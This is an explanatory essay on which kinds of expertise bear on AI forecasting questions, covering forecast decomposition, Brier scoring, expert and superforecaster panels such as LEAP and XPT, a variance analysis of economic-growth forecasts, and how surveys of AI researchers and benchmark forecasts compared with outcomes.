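# Which kinds of expertise bear on which AI forecasting questions

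## What AI forecasts ask, and who is asked

AI forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and how they will affect the economy and public life. Governments use these estimates to plan regulation, and companies use them to decide what to build. The estimates come from surveys of specialists, forecasting tournaments, prediction markets, and models that extend trends in computing power. The estimates often differ, partly because a forecast that reads like one claim usually contains several.

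For the forecast "AI will do most office work by 2032" to come true, somebody must build a system that can do the work, which includes drafting a letter and noticing that it contradicts last month's contract. Running the system must cost less than employing a clerk, or not much more. Compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems, must be plentiful enough for the system to do millions of jobs at once, and that depends on chip factories and power stations. Firms have to buy the system and rearrange their work around it. The law has to allow a machine to do things for which a named person is now responsible, such as signing off an audit. Customers, unions and voters have to put up with the result. Each of these conditions is a component of the forecast, meaning a separate question that someone could ask and answer by itself. A forecaster who is right about five of them and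 wrong about the sixth will still get the forecast wrong.

A forecast about "most office work" is vague because the phrase could mean most tasks, most paid hours or most jobs. Careful wording helps, but a forecast can still have several components. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is good by the standards of the field, but it still combines capability, price and commercial release, and it leaves out whether any employer uses the system.

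In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, widely used products contain it, and it affects productivity, labour markets or security. They note that AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists usually forecast the third. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may seem to contradict each other, but both could be right because they have answered different questions. The scheme is coarser than the list of components above, because compute, law and public reaction can speed up or hold back every stage.

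### The people usually consulted

AI researchers do technical work on machine learning, in universities or companies. They see methods fail as well as succeed, and they can often tell whether a new result reflects a general advance or a trick that works on one test. Few of them have seen firsthand how businesses in other industries adopt new software, such as when an insurance company replaces its claims system.

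Insiders are employees of leading AI companies who see unreleased models and results. A new capability normally exists inside the company that developed it before outsiders can try it, so for a while only insiders can observe it. Sarma and colleagues consider the leading companies best placed to track how much AI is speeding up AI research. But they want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, because an employer's prospects may bias a forecast.

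Economists work with wages, prices and output, and with the records of earlier technologies. They know how long it can take for an invention's productivity gains to appear in the statistics. Policy researchers follow bills, agencies and court cases, and have a sense of how often announced rules become binding. For questions about misuse, the relevant people are domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the question's subject. They know things that an AI system's test scores don't show. A virologist knows which laboratory steps go wrong even for experienced people, and a network defender knows what an intruder has to do after getting in.

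Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasting. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They have no inside information about AI, but they have long practice at turning scattered public evidence into probabilities and then finding out whether they were right, feedback that most researchers and economists never get.

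Since 2026, AI has been another generalist forecaster that people can consult. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that language models did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters on 464 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on a standing test by July 2026, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals on Metaculus finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. A gap that small could easily be luck. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats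 top humans on ordinary questions and asks how far this success carries over to unusual ones, such as conditional forecasts (forecasts of one thing on the assumption that another has happened). General forecasting skill is now easy to get, which makes it more important to know what specialists can add to it.

### How forecasts are scored

A forecast can be scored only if it states a probability and everyone can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. The gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 square to 0.04 and 0.09, and the Brier score is their average, 0.065. Someone who answers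 50% to everything scores 0.25. Someone who gives 95% to both events scores about 0.45, because the confident mistake on the second event has a squared gap of about 0.90.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Overstating or understating one's confidence worsens the score on average.

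Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing very little. Suppose the event happens on 20 of 100 questions, which makes the base rate, or the frequency of the event in comparable cases, 20%. A forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A better-informed colleague gives 60% to 25 of the questions, and 15 of those events happen. The colleague gives the other 75 about 7%, and five happen. The colleague is just as well calibrated but scores about 0.107. Subject knowledge should improve scores in this way, by helping forecasters tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

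Forecasts that are well calibrated overall can still be poorly calibrated in a particular field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

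A forecast cannot be scored until its outcome is known. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, by the end of the year. It also asked whether most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, put the date at 2050. The software forecasts can be scored within months, but the AGI forecasts may not be scored for decades. Some AGI forecasts could also be scored sooner than others. If the panel agrees in 2031 that AGI has arrived, people who expected it soon will be proved right that year, whereas those who expect it never to arrive cannot be proved right until the end of the century. Early results on such questions therefore tend to favor people who expected fast progress. Prediction markets do not remove the delay,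 as Sarma and colleagues point out, because a bet on a distant event ties up the bettor's money until the bet is settled.

The natural remedy is to find who is accurate on short-range questions and trust those people on long-range ones. This is worth trying, but the evidence so far is discouraging. That evidence comes from one of the two projects that supply most of the data on how different groups forecast AI.

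### LEAP and XPT

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel began with 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers), along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each round has five or six questions, drawn from five categories: inputs (such as investment and electricity), capabilities, adoption, impacts, and broad scenarios. Panellists see background data and the exact rules for deciding each question, and they can win prizes for accuracy. Outside data decide some questions, while the panel's own later answers decide others, such as the one about AGI. On those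 questions, panellists are predicting what their colleagues will say, which may differ from what happens.

The panel is broad, but only 20 of its 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the industry group's median should not be read as the view of those companies' employees. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which AI risk is a common concern, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of participants. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances and found the main results unchanged.

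Forecasts from the four expert groups (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers) differed little, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Which experts one consults may still matter, because individuals differed a great deal. Disagreement between people accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and uncertainty within each person's own answer accounted for the rest. The median expert also spent only 44 minutes on the survey, or about eight minutes a question, with the same background material as everyone else. Under those conditions, an economist answering a question about a mathematics test, or a computer scientist answering one about working hours, may be drawing mostly on common knowledge. Similar forecasts can also be similarly wrong, and it won't be clear whether any group is more accurate than the others until questions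 resolve.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) has had longer to produce such results. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group changed the other's views much.

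By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, and experts answering within their own fields, were almost equally accurate on them. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, so the scores are not a reason to trust the worried forecasters over the unworried, or the reverse. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

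The overall result is an average over mixed questions, so it cannot show that experts and superforecasters are interchangeable. Suppose one group scores 0.10 on ten questions about AI and 0.30 on ten about energy, while another group does the reverse. Both average 0.20, which doesn't help someone choose between them for a question about AI. Something similar happened in the tournament. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI results that occurred, but superforecasters came closer on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

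Even that split is hard to interpret. In both fields the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. Progress was fast in AI and slow in hydrogen, so a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field would produce the same pattern as real insight into AI and poor insight into energy. There were few AI questions, and a single surprise about the pace of the field could have decided most of them. Many of the other questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which favored forecasts of little change. This is partly why individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Results on such questions provide little evidence about who forecasts best when a great deal changes.

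Older research does not fill the gap. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with skilled generalists. In the best of them, health professionals and forecasters did about equally well. The reviewers suspected that expertise might help more in a complex subject like machine learning, but were only 40% confident.

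There is probably no single useful answer to whether experts or superforecasters are better at predicting AI. It is more useful to ask, for each component of a forecast, whether the people who work on that component know something a careful generalist could not find in the public record, and whether that knowledge has made their forecasts of it more accurate.

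## Splitting a forecast into parts and finding the part that decides it

The forecast that AI will do most office work by 2032 is too vague to split into parts. A version that people could check afterwards might be that, in the last quarter of 2032, AI will do at least half of the office tasks that US workers did in 2025, weighted by the hours those tasks took, according to a named survey. This specifies the place, date, threshold and source. It also helps to agree beforehand on what happens if the source disappears. When Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, they planned to take the answer from future editions of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If the bank stopped running the study, a panel would pick a substitute.

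The forecaster next lists what must be true for the outcome to happen, leaving out anything the outcome could happen without. For office work, the list includes affordable computing but not the on-time release of one company's next model, because a rival's model would do just as well. Items left off the list can still change the odds, so the forecaster should consider them when answering the question they affect. Long lists are risky because it is easy to keep inventing obstacles and forget that most have several ways around them.

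The components then need a causal order. The economist Tom Cunningham's *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) arranges the available data in a sequence that works for many economic forecasts: what AI can do, its effect on users' productivity, adoption (people's or firms' first and continued use of a product), the tasks people use it for, and finally hiring, wages and output. Later components also affect earlier ones. Adoption brings in revenue, which pays for chips, which make better models possible. Giving each component a date accounts for this, because adoption in 2028 can affect the models of 2030 but not those of 2027.

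Finally, the forecaster asks about each component on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Otherwise, a single answer can mix judgments about several components. An economist who expects AI to do 10% of office work in 2032 may think that firms are slow to change, or may doubt that the AI will be good enough, and the forecaster can't tell which from the number. If the question assumes that AI can already do the work, the answer reflects how quickly the economist expects firms to adopt it.

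The assumption in a conditional forecast needs to be defined as carefully as the outcome. Karger and colleagues counted a capability as achieved only if a system could do the task about as reliably as professionals, and for no more than a professional's pay for the same time. They also told respondents that regulation or social norms could still delay its use. But a conditional forecast doesn't estimate cause and effect, because a world with rapid AI progress by 2030 would probably differ from a slower one in other ways, such as how much companies invested. Those factors may account for some of the difference in growth.

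Asking for an overall forecast as well checks whether a person's answers are consistent. Suppose someone gives slow progress a 40% chance, moderate progress 45% and rapid progress 15%, and expects average growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three cases. Their overall forecast should then be the weighted average, 2.75%. If they forecast 5% instead, at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

### Finding the part that carries the uncertainty

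The part of a forecast that people argue about most is not always the part that affects it most. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI capable of most office work exists by 2032, and a 30% chance that firms would use it for most office work if it did. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance of both. Learning for certain that the capability will exist would raise the forecast only to 30%, while learning that firms would use it that widely would raise it to 80%. A definite no on either question would lower it to zero.

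We can measure this with variance, the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean. Counting the outcome as 1 or 0, the variance of the office-work forecast is 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.18. If the two components are independent, learning how the capability component turns out removes 8% of that variance on average, and learning how the firm component turns out removes 74%. The remainder goes away only when both are known. The person to consult is therefore someone who knows how companies adopt software, provided that such a person can predict whether they will. A component may carry most of the uncertainty because nobody knows the answer, in which case consulting an expert helps very little.

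### The variance decomposition

Karger and colleagues applied this reasoning to forecasts of the US economy from many people at once, which adds a complication: the forecasts vary because individuals are unsure and also because they disagree. Their method imagines drawing a scenario for AI progress at random, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's range of expectations for the scenario. Forecasters who thought the scenario likely have a greater chance of selection. The variance of the result has four parts:

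V[Y] = E[V[Y | R, I]] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

Y is the growth rate, R indicates whether progress is rapid, and I is the forecaster. E means an average, V means a variance, and the vertical bar means "given".

- E[V[Y | R, I]] is each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known. Even a person certain that progress will be rapid may not know whether growth will be 3% or 6%.
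- E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] is disagreement about growth in the same scenario, with one forecaster expecting an average of 3% and another 8%.
- E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Here E[Y | R] replaces individual growth forecasts with the group's average for each scenario, so that only the scenario probabilities still differ between people.
- V(E[E[Y | R] | I]) is disagreement about those probabilities.

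For example, two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, might split their growth forecasts by whether the rapid scenario happens. A gives the scenario a 40% probability and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. B gives it a 10% probability and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Both use a standard deviation of 0.9 points for growth in the rapid scenario and 0.6 points otherwise.

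A and B give the rapid scenario an average probability of 25%. A's forecast counts four times as much as B's in that scenario because A thought it four times as likely, so the group's average growth there is 7.6%. In the other scenario it is 2.24%. The variance between scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)², or about 5.39. Personal uncertainty within the scenarios adds 0.47 and disagreement within them adds 0.19, for a total of 6.05. The difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance, so anyone who could tell A and B how fast AI will progress would be worth consulting.

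Of that 89%, only 11 percentage points come from A and B's sharp disagreement about how probable the rapid scenario is. The other 78 points come from neither of them knowing which scenario will happen.

### What the survey found

The real forecasts came from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, far longer than the early rounds of LEAP. The experts were a small, self-selected group out of the 4,866 whom Karger and colleagues had contacted. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match the economists they had invited.

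Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work. Respondents then forecast growth and other outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario. They gave a full range (10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so the decomposition treats slow and moderate progress as one case.

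The table compares the invented pair with the 121 economists and AI experts together, for average annual growth in 2045–2049.

| Source of variance | Invented pair | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth in a known scenario | 7.8% | 69.1% |
| Disagreement about growth in a known scenario | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.2% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 11% | 0.3% |

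For the real experts, about 95% of the variance lies within scenarios, so learning for certain which scenario will describe 2030 would remove only about 5% of it on average. The standard deviation of their growth forecasts would fall from 2.24 percentage points to about 2.19. If they learned that progress would be rapid, the standard deviation would rise to 2.63 points, because they are less sure what happens to an economy with AI that good.

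Karger and colleagues repeated the growth calculation for labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work), unemployment, household income and wealth inequality. The scenarios accounted for no more than 7% of the variance for any of these measures, groups or dates.

Someone forecasting growth in the late 2040s would therefore gain little from an expert who knew only how capable AI will be in 2030. Learning which experts are right about how an economy absorbs AI would help more, since their disagreement about that accounts for a quarter of the variance. But the largest share is uncertainty that the experts acknowledge in their own forecasts, and choosing between experts won't remove it.

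### How far to trust the 5%

The biggest problem is timing. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, and AI can change a great deal in the following 15 or 20 years. One economist in the survey expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whichever scenario came true in 2030. Disagreement about progress after 2030 is disagreement about capabilities, but the calculation counts it as variance within a scenario. The forecasts for 2030, by contrast, end too early. They cover growth from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, but the scenario describes the end of 2030, so its best AI may arrive too late to affect the growth figure.

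Combining the slow and moderate scenarios matters less, because the experts' median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 were close, at 2.4% and 3.0%. On a rough calculation, separating them would raise the 5% by only one or two percentage points. The effect of the rapid scenario's breadth is harder to assess. Two people could both assume rapid progress while one imagined AI just past the threshold and the other imagined something far beyond it, and the difference between their forecasts would look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

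The exclusions are more troubling. Karger and colleagues calculated each person's range for slow or moderate progress from the two ranges they had. When the implied variance was negative, they dropped the answer as incoherent. For 2045–2049 growth, this removed about 16% of the economists' answers and 13% of the AI experts'. A negative variance is most likely when someone thinks rapid progress is fairly probable and expects it to change growth a lot, so the rule tends to remove answers from the people whose forecasts depend most on that scenario.

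Forecaster A would probably be one of them. A's true 10th and 90th percentiles for overall growth are about 1.4% and 8.6%. A bell curve with those percentiles has a variance of about 7.9, but the gap between A's two scenarios alone contributes 8.6. A hasn't made a mistake; the mismatch arises because a single-peaked bell curve is being fitted to beliefs with two peaks. Karger and colleagues note that the curve-fitting could explain some of the incoherence.

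They also capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. For someone who gives a 20% chance to a scenario with 30% growth and otherwise expects 2.5%, the variance between scenarios is 121 without the cap and 9 with it. The cap also trims variance within scenarios, so it isn't clear whether it raises or lowers the 5%. But with the cap, the method can barely register a belief in explosive growth, which some of the experts held.

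The scenario probabilities are respondents' forecasts of which description a panel of experts would choose most often at the end of 2030, so they include guesses about how the panel would judge mixed evidence. Respondents also saw an earlier group's average expectations (30% of the panel choosing slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid), which may have made their answers more alike and hidden some disagreement about AI.

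Most of these problems would make the 5% too low. Comparing the main study with a shorter version of the survey, which the LEAP panel answered in February 2026, avoids the curve-fitting, the cap and the related exclusions. The panel's median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, but the median growth forecast for 2045–2049 was almost the same, at 3.0% compared with 2.9%. This is weak evidence because the two groups contained different people, but it fits the idea that expectations about AI in 2030 have little influence on these experts' long-run growth forecasts. The survey does not settle the wider question of how much AI capabilities matter by 2050.

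### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. Karger and colleagues quote the central claim: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters broadly agree on AI's present effects, how quickly it spreads, and how well its services can substitute for human ones, and their forecasts differ because they disagree about what future AI will be like.

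The published forecasts give this view some support. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares many of them, including a Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. In the earlier essay, Cunningham points out that two prominent academic estimates, 0.06% a year from Daron Acemoglu and 1% a year from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in effect assume that AI will not improve. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, by contrast, model a transition to AI that automates everything, in which output triples in 15 years, or grows nearly 8% a year. In a model from the research group Epoch AI, full automation arrives in 2034, by which time world output has grown tenfold. These authors could agree completely about economics and still publish very different numbers, because their assumptions about AI differ. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement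 on AI and the Economy* (2026) similarly lists three questions that divide the forecasts, the first of which is which jobs AI can automate.

The two conclusions are partly about different things. Cunningham compared forecasts that rested on different assumptions about AI, chosen by the forecasters themselves, while Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same assumptions and still found a good deal of disagreement. Even when asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only about 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The gap between that forecast and the numbers in Korinek and Suh's model is hard to explain without a disagreement about economics.

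Cunningham's side can reasonably reply that the economists may not have taken the scenario seriously. Karger and colleagues themselves suggest that the historical charts in the survey may have anchored people to past growth rates, and that their sample may have missed people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations. Their case is therefore stronger for disagreements among economists than for the dispute between economists and the most bullish people in AI companies.

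A better survey could narrow this down by describing AI's capabilities in detail for a given year, say 2040, and asking about growth over the next five years. It would have no cap on growth, ask for a full range in every scenario, and recruit people known to expect explosive growth. If the forecasts converged as the description of the AI became more exact, Cunningham would be right. If they stayed far apart, the dispute would be about economics, and asking about productivity, adoption and wages in turn would show where the forecasters disagree.

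Economists' public statements are less helpful. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on AI in July 2026. According to Axios, the number of signatories soon approached 2,000, by then including people from other fields. The statement warns that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. An economist could sign that whether they gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance or thought it almost certain.

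The researchers hope to learn over time whose predictions were most accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The most informative result would be rapid AI progress by 2030, followed by several years of growth data. Growth near 3% would then count heavily against the people who expect explosive growth, and growth near 10% would count against most of the economists. If AI progress is slow, ordinary growth won't settle what very capable AI does to an economy, because nearly everyone predicted ordinary growth in that case.

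## Judging whether a capability is possible, and when it will arrive

An economist can assume that AI will surpass people at most work by 2030 and forecast economic growth on that basis, but somebody else has to judge whether AI can reach that level, and when. Judging feasibility means deciding whether known or foreseeable methods are good enough to do something at all, while judging timing means estimating when somebody will do it.

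Judging whether a capability is possible requires knowing the methods and obstacles. A researcher who has trained language models to write mathematical proofs knows where the proofs go wrong, whether larger models make fewer mistakes, and whether a computer can check the answers so that the model learns from them. Predicting when the capability will arrive also requires knowing the rates of investment, effort and progress. Suppose the researcher is right that a method will work with a thousand times more computing. That will take 20 years if the computing available for such work doubles every two years, or five years if it quadruples every year, and the researcher's own experiments don't show how fast it will grow.

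Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought all five mattered, but they expected the biggest slowdown from halving the fall in computing costs, and the smallest from halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms, which are the inputs they know best.

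A researcher can show that a capability is feasible with one working method, but showing that it is infeasible requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. The lack of a known method is stronger evidence that a capability is a long way off in fields that turn methods into results slowly, though people often treat the two as equivalent in any field. Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 30% chance of arriving within five years, then learns that it has no known method. In a fast field, perhaps half of the capabilities that arrive within five years have no known method at the start, compared with 90% of those that don't arrive. The chance then falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.63), or 19%. In a slow field, where only a tenth of the arrivals start without a known method and the 90% figure is the same, it falls to about 5%.

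### What AI researchers predicted

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, is the best-known source of dated forecasts from AI researchers. For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each respondent considered four tasks. Half gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For each task, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

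The averaged forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The equivalent date for every occupation was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, because occupations consist largely of tasks. Respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but one possibility they suggest is that people may have pictured adoption when they read about occupations. If so, some of the answers about occupations were partly forecasts of how employers would behave.

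The form of the question mattered too. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that half of the sample gave a probability that machines could do every task within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. The other half said how long it would take for the probability to reach 50%, and their median answer was also 20 years. Individuals disagreed widely as well. When Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%, and the median forecast reached 50% in 2073. Someone who wants a single date from the survey can choose 2047, 2073 or 2116, and knowing more about machine learning won't help them choose.

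An unusual sample doesn't seem to explain this, since Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in the journal version of the paper that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The forecast dates were also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys moved only one year on average. Some revision was reasonable because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, but it is odd that the date for all tasks moved so much further than the dates for individual tasks.

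Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* offers some evidence on the other side. It looked back at the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers predicted 32 milestones, and concluded that overall they had got the pace "just right". That is a respectable result for six years of forecasts, but an average can hide large errors in both directions.

Older predictions have a worse record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled both those of non-experts and earlier ones that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 survey's median of 20 years falls in the same range. It could still be right, but people may say "20 years" when they think something is possible and can't yet see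 how to do it.

### Famous problems in mathematics

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered these prizes for seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the more than 1,000 respondents to the December 2024 edition gave a median date of about 2054. That was slightly later than the 2023 survey had implied.

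Todd reports that AI solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Researchers had estimated 21 months earlier that this was about 30 years away. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so luck on one problem does not explain the researchers' error.

The panellists of LEAP, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, had done somewhat better a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. As on most LEAP questions, the four expert groups gave similar answers, so knowledge of machine learning made no visible difference. One event can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, so the reasons panellists gave are more informative.

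Many of those with low forecasts argued that current language models could not produce the new concepts such a proof would need. One mathematician pointed out that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. This is a fair description of the obstacle, but it doesn't indicate when AI might overcome it. Others cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, but that requirement has no bearing on when a proof appears.

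Another common argument was that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−0.04t). Counting from September 2025, that gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures almost match the panel's medians. But mathematicians worked without much help from AI in those 25 years, so using the same rate for the next five years assumes that AI won't speed up the work, which is what's in question.

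### Forecasts of test scores

Questions about test scores are better for comparing groups, because their answers are numbers and they resolve quickly. LEAP has asked about three measures that AI has since caught up with or overtaken. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The 80% time horizon, from the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI system can complete with 80% success.

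The table gives median forecasts from Murphy and colleagues, Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, and from the institute's later survey of AI timelines.

| Measure and date | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | close to experts | 27% | 40% |
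| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | close to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | close to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | below 23% | below 23% | at least 33% by about the start of 2026 |
| METR 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

Every group's forecasts were too low on the first two measures, and the public's were the lowest on FrontierMath. The median expert gave only a one-in-four chance that the FrontierMath score would pass 93% by the end of 2030, but it passed that level more than four years before then. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected a score of 33% for 2030, and AI reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

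These results need some discounting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) says a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the 94% is not strictly comparable with earlier scores. The LiveCodeBench Pro outcome by the end of 2025 is also uncertain. Todd puts it at 53% and the Forecasting Research Institute at 33%, on a set that had only 15 hard problems, according to a reader's comment. Todd also sits on the LEAP panel, so the forecasts being scored included Todd's own. Finally, Todd could count 2030 forecasts that AI had already beaten, but not yet those that will prove too high.

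Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest. Most had a few years' experience in AI and expected very rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. They were too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks (62%, against an outcome of 82%) and too high on a set of software repairs (88%, against 80.9%). Expecting fast progress does not seem to explain their accuracy, because within the group, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later.

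### Experts, superforecasters and the trend

Superforecasters used to be more cautious than domain experts about AI progress. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to four AI results that later occurred, while superforecasters gave 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, domain experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

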